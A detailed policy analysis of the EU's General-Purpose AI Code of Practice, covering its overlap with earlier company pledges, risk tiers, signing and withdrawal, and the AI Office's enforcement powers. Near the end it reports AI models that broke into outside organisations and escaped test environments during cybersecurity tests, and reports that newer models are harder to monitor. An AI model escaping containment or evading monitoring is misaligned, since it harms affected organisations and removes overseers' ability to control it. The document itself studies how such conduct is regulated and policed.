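| White House 4: reward outsiders who find flaws | Measure 3.5, Appendix 4.5 | Equal | Bounties are more optional, but evaluators get free access |
| White House 5: mark AI-generated content | None | Absent | A separate EU code covers this |
| White House 6: publish a report on each major model | Measure 10.2 | Weaker | The duty to publish is conditional |
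| White House 7: prioritise research on societal risks | None | Absent | |
| White House 8: help with society's greatest challenges | None | Absent | |

The rating for Seoul IV needs a qualification, because the Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses purely for its own research. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Seoul promise is broader here because it also covers development. Papadatos considers the Code's gap crucial for loss of control, because a model can act in unintended ways inside a company as well as outside it.

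Under Seoul II, companies promised to seek outside input and to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. The second rating for this commitment also matters in practice, because a signatory that consults nobody about its thresholds can satisfy Measure 1.1 by writing in its framework that outside input plays no part in its decisions.

### The promises that fall outside the chapter

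Marking AI-generated content is a legal duty in the EU, but the Code's safety and security chapter does not cover it. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission published a second voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet transparency duties that applied from 2 August. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Companies following this second code combine several techniques, including digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique is enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. These deadlines and techniques are much more precise than the White House promise, which had no date. But a company can sign one code without the other, so its signature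 on the General-Purpose AI Code does not show whether it will watermark its content.

The White House promises to research societal risks and to work on problems such as climate change have no matching measure in the Code. The chapter's opening principles encourage signatories to advance the science of AI safety, but none of the measures requires them to spend money or publish research. This is a small loss because both promises were vague.

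The Code's weaker treatment of bias matters more. In 2023, companies promised that their testers would give significant attention to societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The Code includes discrimination and privacy only as examples of risks that a signatory must consider when it lists possible systemic risks. The signatory has to analyse them fully only if it concludes that they are systemic. Under the Act, this means that they are specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. A company could reasonably argue that bias in hiring advice is not specific to those capabilities, because much weaker models show it too.

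*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension among the drafters over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that already affect vulnerable people. Giving them equal weight would have made costs harder for companies to predict. The paper also points out that the final list of four mandatory risks barely mentions fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation.

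### What the public gets to see

Under the Seoul commitments, companies are expected to disclose by default and need a reason to withhold something. Measure 10.2 instead requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets them leave out sensitive commercial information. The measure does not specify who judges what is necessary, so the signatory initially decides.

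A company also does not have to publish a summary of a model's report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A model qualifies if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different dangers. The reference model must either have been through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A reference model of the second kind may never have been assessed under the Code, but the company must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that releases a cheaper, weaker version of its flagship model will often be able to use this exemption.

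Commentators disagree about how much this condition limits the duty to publish. AI Frontiers lists publication among the Code's advances and describes it as mandatory. CSET (2025) says the limits on the duty significantly reduce public scrutiny. CSET's reading is closer to the text, because the condition applies to every summary. Even a published summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

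The AI Office, by contrast, receives the frameworks in full, and the Model Reports too unless national security law requires redactions. It can ask for more samples from an evaluation and for records of key decisions. So signing gives the regulator a good deal of information that customers, researchers and journalists don't get. For them, the Seoul promise of public transparency is still the better basis for demanding documents, at least from signatories that made it.

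The Code's transparency chapter does not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories complete a form describing each model's design, training data and energy use. They give this information to the AI Office on request, and normally within 14 days to companies building on the model. They must publish contact details, but the Code only recommends publishing the documentation itself. CAIDP, a group that took part in the drafting, objected to this arrangement in the third draft, warning that it moved the text away from the spirit of the Act.

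### Why the Code resembles the pledges

The overlap with Seoul is deliberate. Article 56 of the AI Act instructs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The drafters adopted this as a working principle, which the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) interprets to include standards and metrics from national AI safety institutes and standards bodies. The final chapter also gives it as one reason for the list of four mandatory risks. Prović therefore describes the Code as a way to formalise emerging international norms, except mainly for copyright, where the rules come from existing EU law.

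Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first draft attracted 354 responses and the second 336.

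The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included examples of key performance indicators, which measure progress against a commitment. The drafters removed them from the third draft and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that they also moved part of the indicators' content into the measures. Article 56 allowed the drafters to drop the indicators because it calls for indicators only "as appropriate".

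Without indicators, the AI Office has to judge compliance largely from each company's own account. Two signatories may define and measure the same risk differently, and the Code does not provide a common figure for comparing them. But a company can meet a fixed indicator without becoming safer, and the indicator may be out of date by the next generation of models. The drafters considered both dangers, and their principles for the third draft included making measures hard to circumvent and allowing rapid updates.

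Several other provisions changed between the third draft and the final version:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | The risk assessment "informs" the decision | The company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Protection of weights | At least level 3 on a security scale from RAND, a research organisation, or equivalent | The company sets its own goal, which must cover a defined group of non-state attackers |
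| Staff who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Outside assessment before release | Independent assessment of systemic risks, including model evaluations | Independent model evaluations, with an exemption if no qualified evaluator can be found |

The first change brought the Code closer to the Seoul promise to halt, at least in wording. The other three gave companies more freedom. The change on staff matters most to anyone relying on a signature, because employees are often the first to know when a company departs from its framework. A signatory must still promote a healthy risk culture, but non-retaliation is now only one of seven possible signs of it.

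### The promise not to deploy, step by step

The Code adds to the Seoul promise to halt but leaves part of it unchanged. The company in the earlier example sets its biological threshold at a model that can guide a complete novice through making a pandemic virus. The Seoul text would let that company release its model after one short test.

If the company signs the Code, Measure 1.1 requires it to describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework. The company must also divide each risk into levels, which the Code calls tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need on reaching each one. It must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates, but the company must explain the assumptions behind it.

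Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be above the current model's capabilities. For risks outside the mandatory list, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but biological weapons are on the list, so it must use tiers for them. The novice threshold could meet all three conditions, but it would be harder to justify, because the Code's description of biological risk covers making attacks more damaging as well as making them possible for more people. A framework that considered only novices would leave out the risk of the model helping a trained biologist build a more damaging weapon.

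The company must also leave a safety margin, which the Seoul text did not require. Suppose a hypothetical company treats the tier as reached when novices using the model complete 50% of a set of laboratory planning tasks, and in its tests they complete 42%. Without a margin, the model falls below the tier. The Code requires the company to allow for improvements after the test, for testers who failed to draw out everything the model can do, and for users who get round the safeguards. If results for its earlier models typically rose by 10 percentage points after a period of public use, the adjusted result is 52%, which puts the model in the tier.

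When a model reaches a tier, the company applies the safeguards planned for that tier and assesses the risk again. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it then judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict access, or withdraw or recall it, "as necessary", then add safeguards and assess the risk again. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises this as a duty to "restrict or refrain from deployment". A company might therefore comply by offering the model only to vetted laboratories. The same duty applies if the company can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

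In this example, the company chose the tasks, the 50% line, the size of the margin and the safeguards, and decided whether the result was good enough. The Code leaves all of these decisions with the company rather than the AI Office, but requires the company to explain them. The Model Report must contain a detailed justification, the size of the margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

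The yearly review creates another record. In it, the company must consider whether its framework will suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months, and must note and explain any failure to follow the framework. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to record their own lapses. However, the Code's measure on notifying the AI Office refers only to the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to request the review.

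Suppose the company then raises its line from 50% to 70%. It must explain and date the change in its changelog. If it had earlier forecast that a model would reach the tier in March, and it raised the line in February, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the science had changed or only the release schedule.

CSET goes further, arguing that setting criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, but the Code does not quite guarantee this. The two-week minimum appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updating one has no equivalent. If the minimum does not apply to updates, a company could approve a looser threshold on Monday, release its model on Tuesday, and send the AI Office the new framework the following Monday, within the five business days allowed. It would have to defend the change only after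 the model was in use.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Supporters of the Code can argue that an outsider with access to the documents could check compliance with much of it. An official with no training in virology could see whether a framework contains a forecast, whether a Model Report includes five samples from each evaluation, or whether a company reported a security breach within five days. Few of the Seoul commitments can be checked this way. Prović, who works at the AI Office, argues that the Code covers the same actions as the pledges but leaves less room for interpretation of how companies should carry them out, because it has templates, timelines and formal structures.

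Papadatos emphasises a different benefit. Companies had typically only compared test results with a capability threshold. The Code also requires them to work out how a capability could lead to harm and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. A company that does this might discover a danger its tests had missed, which would be useful even if no official reads the analysis.

The main objection is that a company can carry out every step and still accept more risk than most people would. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or shown how to verify that a system stays within it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code requires measurable tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk but gives companies too little guidance on turning these into a risk management system that works.

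Aviation has a more definite standard. According to AI Frontiers, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. The manufacturer still does the engineering and much of the testing, but it does not choose that limit.

Papadatos would like future AI rules to set explicit limits too, but accepts that this is difficult while methods for measuring the risks are immature. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model helps someone start a pandemic. A precise limit written in 2025 might therefore have been little more than a guess. It could also have given false reassurance, because companies would have had to show compliance using estimates that nobody could test.

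That argument explains why the Code has no figure for catastrophic risk, but not why companies should set the limit themselves. Governments could set thresholds for capabilities, which are easier to measure than the probability of disaster. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including when a model's help with biological or chemical weapons would become too dangerous. The Code appeared more than a year later without any such thresholds.

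The Code limits companies' choice of tiers by requiring them to be "appropriate". This means that a tier must be suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether the company relies on best practice, the state of the art or something better. But the Code defines best practice as what providers of these models themselves accept as the best available method. If most of them chose lenient thresholds, each could cite the others in its defence. The state of the art is a more demanding standard because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology. To challenge a threshold that the whole industry shared, the AI Office would probably have to rely on that standard and show that research supported a stricter threshold.

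## What a company takes on by signing

Signing the Code has modest legal force, which limits how firmly the AI Office can hold a company to the Code's measures. A signatory chooses the Code as its way of showing that it complies with the AI Act, but it takes on no new legal duty, and its older pledges remain voluntary.

### The Act, the Code and the pledges

The legal duties come from the Act. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk,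 Article 55 also requires providers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

The requirement to write a safety framework and a Model Report comes from the Code, not from either article. A provider that prefers another method has to convince the Commission that the method is adequate.

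Signing the Code does not make a company's voluntary pledges legally binding. A signatory that promised the White House to prioritise research on societal risks could drop that research without breaching the Code or the Act, because neither requires it. Where a pledge and the Act cover the same subject, the AI Office can enforce only the Act. A company may send the AI Office the same safety framework it published after the Seoul summit. If it later ignores that framework, officials could cite the document as evidence of what the company once thought necessary, but they could not enforce the Seoul promise.

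| | AI Act | The Code | Pledges of 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Every provider on the EU market | Signatories, for the chapters they signed | Nobody by law; companies that made the pledge said they would |
| What it does | Creates legal duties | Offers a way to show compliance with those duties | States what a company intends to do |
| Can a company leave? | Only by leaving the EU market | Yes, at any time | There is no procedure, but nothing in the texts prevents it |
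| Can a breach bring a fine under the Act? | Yes | Only if the company also breaches the Act | No |

### Signing in full or in part

Any provider, or company that expects to become one, can sign by emailing a completed form to the AI Office. The European Commission asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. But the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a way for providers to "signal their intent to adhere". Consistent with this, the European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider for infringing the Act or failing to meet certain demands from regulators, but does not make breaking the Code a separate ground.

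There is no deadline for signing. The AI Office asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that it would know who intended to use the Code when the Act's duties began on 2 August. A company that did not sign then can still join, for example shortly before it releases its first model with systemic risk.

A company can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the duties in the chapters it left out. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. *Article 56* provides for partial adherence only in the opposite case, where a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limits itself to the Article 53 duties. By accepting xAI's signature, the Commission has in effect extended the option to providers whose models do pose systemic risk.

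A developer that has no models with systemic risk can still volunteer for the safety and security chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter covers. The European Commission's list of signatories does not show which small developers have done this. Anyone who finds a company on the list should therefore check whether it makes a model with systemic risk before assuming that it follows the safety measures.

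Because of the first-year grace period, early signatories did not have to follow every measure immediately. The Commission gave cybersecurity as an example, since a company may need time to protect its model weights to the Code's standard. A gap between the Code and a signatory's conduct before August 2026 is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A company that signs now should not count on the same leniency.

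A signature covers only the text the company signed. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. If the text changes, the AI Office will send the new version to signatories and invite them to sign again. The Commission's guidance does not explain what happens to a signatory that declines. The company could perhaps keep following the old version, but the Commission might no longer accept that version as adequate. A reluctant company could therefore move away from the Code by declining an update, without announcing that it had withdrawn.

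A signatory may also withdraw outright at any time. The guidance sets no notice period, requires no reason and mentions no penalty. The company would still have its duties under the Act, but the AI Office would treat it as a non-signatory.

### What signatories gain

The main benefit of signing is more predictable enforcement. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Officials can compare a company's documents with the Code's published measures, so the company knows in advance what they will look for. The Commission also promises signatories increased trust and a lighter administrative burden.

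Signing saves paperwork only relative to not signing, because a signatory with a systemic-risk model still has to produce a safety framework and Model Reports. A non-signatory must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code, so the Code influences even companies that refuse to sign it. For example, a non-signatory that tests a model only with its own staff would have to acknowledge that the Code normally requires outside testers too, and then argue that internal testing meets the legal duty just as well.

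Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. These requests can continue throughout a model's life and cover changes made after release. The Commission says it will typically need more detail from these companies because it knows less about how they comply. A company deciding whether to sign would still see the extra requests as a reason to sign.

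Under this approach, companies outside the Code may face closer questioning than signatories, because the AI Office will rely more on signatories' own reports. That is a sensible use of the Office's time if signatories do what they report, but it could help a company that follows the Code only on paper, which is a problem for anyone relying on its signature.

Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must take into account any commitments a provider made in a code of practice, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that had followed most of the Code would presumably ask for a reduction. The Commission could reply that a signatory knew what good practice required and had less excuse for falling short.

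Signatories also join a forum called the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office announced on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chairs the group, which aims to help companies apply the Code consistently. This could matter a good deal because many measures depend on words such as "appropriate". If the members agree on a demanding interpretation, a company will find it harder to defend a weak one. They might instead prefer an interpretation that is convenient for all of them, though the AI Office, as chair, could object.

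### Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, although some summaries suggest it does. Under such a presumption, the authorities treat a company as complying with a legal requirement unless they have evidence that it does not. Article 53 reserves the presumption for companies that meet harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It covers only the duties that the standard covers. Article 55 applies the same rule to systemic risk. A provider may use a code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is available.

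The EU's legislators confirmed this in July 2026 when they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for the new rules, describe codes of practice as having limited legal effect and state that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's own objectives, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly state that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

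The Commission has formally endorsed the text of the Code, but it did not assess whether any particular company follows it. In an opinion of 1 August 2025, it found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also accepted the Code's reporting commitments as adequate for the time being, despite the lack of key performance indicators. Given this endorsement, it is understandable that one wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mistakenly says that EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements.

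The distinction would matter in a dispute. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company has dealt properly with the risk of cyberattacks. If the company had met a harmonised standard covering that duty, the AI Office would need evidence to overturn the presumption that it had complied. If the company had followed the Code, its records would count in its favour, but the AI Office could weigh them against its other evidence. It might conclude that the company had completed every step in the Code and still left a serious risk unaddressed.

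In everyday supervision the difference is probably smaller. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so it has little reason to challenge one that adheres thoroughly. But the Commission could change this enforcement policy without new legislation, whereas a company could still rely on a legal presumption if the policy changed.

### The lost power to give the Code general validity

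The Commission once had the power to give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the original Article 56(6), it could do this by approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply an EU law. The Act did not define "general validity". It might have meant that every provider, including those that had refused to sign, had to show compliance by reference to the Code. More narrowly, it might have confirmed the Code's status across the EU and left providers free to show compliance in other ways.

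The Commission never used this power for the Code. It relied on its opinion of August 2025 and a matching assessment by the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Digital Omnibus then abolished the power with effect from 27 July 2026. The legislators reasoned that codes with such limited legal effect did not need an implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

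Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one by implementing act. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus state that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This suggests that the Code still has some official status, although the wording of the two articles alone could imply that it has none.

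The Commission can still impose common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules would presumably apply to both signatories and non-signatories. They are unlikely for now, because the Commission would first have to reverse its favourable view of the Code. But the possibility gives companies a reason not to let the Code fail, since they might have less influence over its replacement than they had over the Code.

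### When a signatory breaks its own safety framework

The hypothetical company from earlier shows how these rules work together. Its model reached a biological risk tier once the company added a safety margin. Suppose its framework requires outside experts to try to break the safeguards of any model in that tier before release. In February 2027 a rival announces a launch date, and the company releases its model without waiting for the experts.

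The company has broken its framework. It has also broken the Code, which requires a signatory to follow its framework as well as write it. If the company went ahead without properly judging the risk to be acceptable, it has broken Commitment 4 too. It is less clear whether it has broken its Seoul promise. The Seoul text lets a company continue if it assesses the remaining risk as below its threshold, and this company could say it made that assessment without the experts.

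Article 55 of the Act requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not require it to follow its own framework. If its staff had attacked the safeguards as thoroughly as outsiders would have, the AI Office might decide that the company had broken the Code but still met its duty under the Act. If nobody had tested the safeguards, the AI Office would have a much stronger case, and could point out that the company itself had considered outside testing necessary for a model this capable. A company with a lenient framework could follow it fully and still breach the Act.

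The model's release date could also matter. If the company had dropped a safeguard from a model already on the market before August 2025, it would have until August 2027 to comply with Article 55. Until then, it could break the Code without breaching that article.

In the February case, the company could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had handled the biological risk properly, and would need other evidence. To fine the company for the release, the Commission would have to find that it had infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. If the company hid the missing test by giving a misleading answer to a request for information, the Commission could fine it for that answer alone, even if its testing turned out to have been adequate.

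Suppose the company withdraws from the Code on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday. The release does not break the Code, because the company is no longer a signatory. Article 55 still applies, and the company must now show by other means that it has reduced the risk. A gap analysis would show the lack of outside experts, since the Code normally requires outside testing. The company's published framework and its Seoul promise remain in place, because neither depends on the Code. The Commission would presumably remove the company's name from its public list, where customers and journalists could notice the change.

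Withdrawing on Wednesday, after the release, would help the company even less, because it would have been a signatory when it ignored its framework. Its most attractive option may be to stay in the Code and remove the requirement for outside experts from its framework before the release. It would have to give the AI Office its reasons, and it would still have to justify not using outside testers, which the Code requires separately. But it would keep the benefits of signing. For anyone relying on a signature, a company's freedom to rewrite its framework is therefore probably a greater weakness than its freedom to withdraw.

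## How a broken promise can be discovered and punished

A signatory that ignores its safety framework risks little unless someone finds out and can act. In the EU, that is mainly the AI Office's job. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, test models, seek corrective measures and prepare fines for the Commission to impose.

### Demanding information

European Commission officials normally start with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets them ask any provider for the documents it must keep under the Act, and for anything else they need to assess whether it complies. Each request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

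This power could fill a gap in the Code, because officials can now ask for a signatory's yearly review of its framework. If the company could not produce one, that would suggest it had not done the review.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to question a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office may refuse such a request. A majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk.

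### Testing the model

A company's answers may be wrong or incomplete, so the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to check compliance if the information the AI Office has gathered is insufficient. It also allows one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, even if the AI Office does not suspect a breach. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation.

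*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run the model, as well as every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose restrictions that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The European Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot track what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company might learn which questions the evaluators ask and train its next model to answer them well.

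This is far more access than the Code gives outside evaluators, and a company cannot negotiate it away. But evaluations take skilled people and time, so the AI Office cannot check every claim in every Model Report this way.

### Corrective measures and binding offers

If officials find a problem, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request changes. The Commission can directly ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. This power does not cover the safety duties in Article 55. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It could therefore ask a company to publish a missing summary of its training data sooner than it could ask for a missing safeguard against biological weapons.

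The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The implementing regulation allows it to impose interim measures before it opens a case, including a ban on releasing a model, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. But officials would have to know about the danger in advance to stop a release, and a signatory may send its Model Report as late as the day of release.

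Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a promise into an obligation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that during talks with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets companies settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law.

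The hypothetical company that released its model without waiting for outside experts could use this procedure. It might offer to have experts attack the model's safeguards within two months, and to do the same before releasing any later model in that risk tier. If the Commission made the offer binding, the company could no longer drop the promise by editing its safety framework, and the Commission could reopen the case if the company broke it.

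However, a binding commitment is hard to enforce if its wording is vague. If the company offered merely to "strengthen its testing process" and the Commission accepted, the Commission would have closed its investigation with little it could enforce. Christoph warns that accepting vague assurances in the first cases would show other providers that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

### Fines

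The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of Article 101 applies the same limit to companies that refuse to provide information or access. Christoph gives a lower limit for these cases, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that those figures come from another article, which covers incorrect information about AI systems.

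If the fine for withholding documents were capped at 1% of turnover, a company whose documents would prove a serious breach could save money by withholding them. With a turnover of €50 billion, it would risk €500 million instead of €1.5 billion. Applying the same 3% limit to withholding documents and to the breach itself removes that incentive, although a company might still prefer a fine for withholding documents to publicity about a dangerous model.

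Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can see the evidence against it, subject to protections for other companies' secrets. It can also appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continued, from the day it ended. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Commission could therefore still fine a company in 2032 or later for skipping a test in 2027.

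### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The AI Office sent one set of questions to developers of the most advanced models. On security, it asked how companies protect their models from people and from other AI systems, and whether they run the models in environments the models cannot escape. It also asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release.

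Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told ECO that the AI Act obliges companies to undergo outside testing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside experts, whereas the Code normally requires them. If the AI Office applies Virkkunen's reading, companies that refused to sign will still face one of the Code's most demanding measures. Virkkunen also told TVN24 that the AI Office had sent companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

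The other set of questions, on copyright and training data, went only to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. This selection fits the office's stated preference for dialogue. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright. Virkkunen later gave about 20, plus about ten asked about safety, so Mondaq's figure may be the approximate total for both sets.

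The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them, but the public cannot tell which other signatories had to answer, or what they said.

### From questions to a possible case

OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer scrutiny because their models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The scientific panel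 held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

In October or early November (accounts differ), the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

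In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined any provider under these rules.

Four months without a fine under the AI Act is not evidence of weak enforcement. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened its first formal case against a large platform within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

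The exchange does show how much the AI Office depends on companies for information. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing. The reporting duty therefore cannot reveal incidents that companies miss.

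### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The planned case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not apply. The answer affects every promise about models still in development.

A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from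 a model's development as well as its use.

Under the lawyers' reading, a company could break its promise to contain a model, let the model damage other companies' systems, and owe the AI Office nothing because the model was not yet on sale. Under the official's reading, the AI Office could act, but only after harm had reached Europe. Under either reading, it would struggle to punish careless testing that caused no damage. The third argument would cover the most cases, but it is the hardest to reconcile with an explicit exemption for testing, and courts may have to decide which reading applies.

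### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

In the spring of 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If all 40 dealt only with the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, about four officials would cover each company. Those four would have to read its framework, Model Reports and incident reports, and be ready to test its models.

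Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has added to the office's work, which now includes supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

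A small team could still be effective, because only a few companies build models with systemic risk and one authority supervises all of them. By contrast, 27 national authorities share the enforcement of Europe's data protection law, which Christoph says has slowed enforcement. The AI Office can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency, the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

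These resources would help most once the office had decided to investigate. They would help less in everyday supervision, because officials have to notice a suspicious Model Report before they can ask anyone to examine it. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, other organisations and two members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

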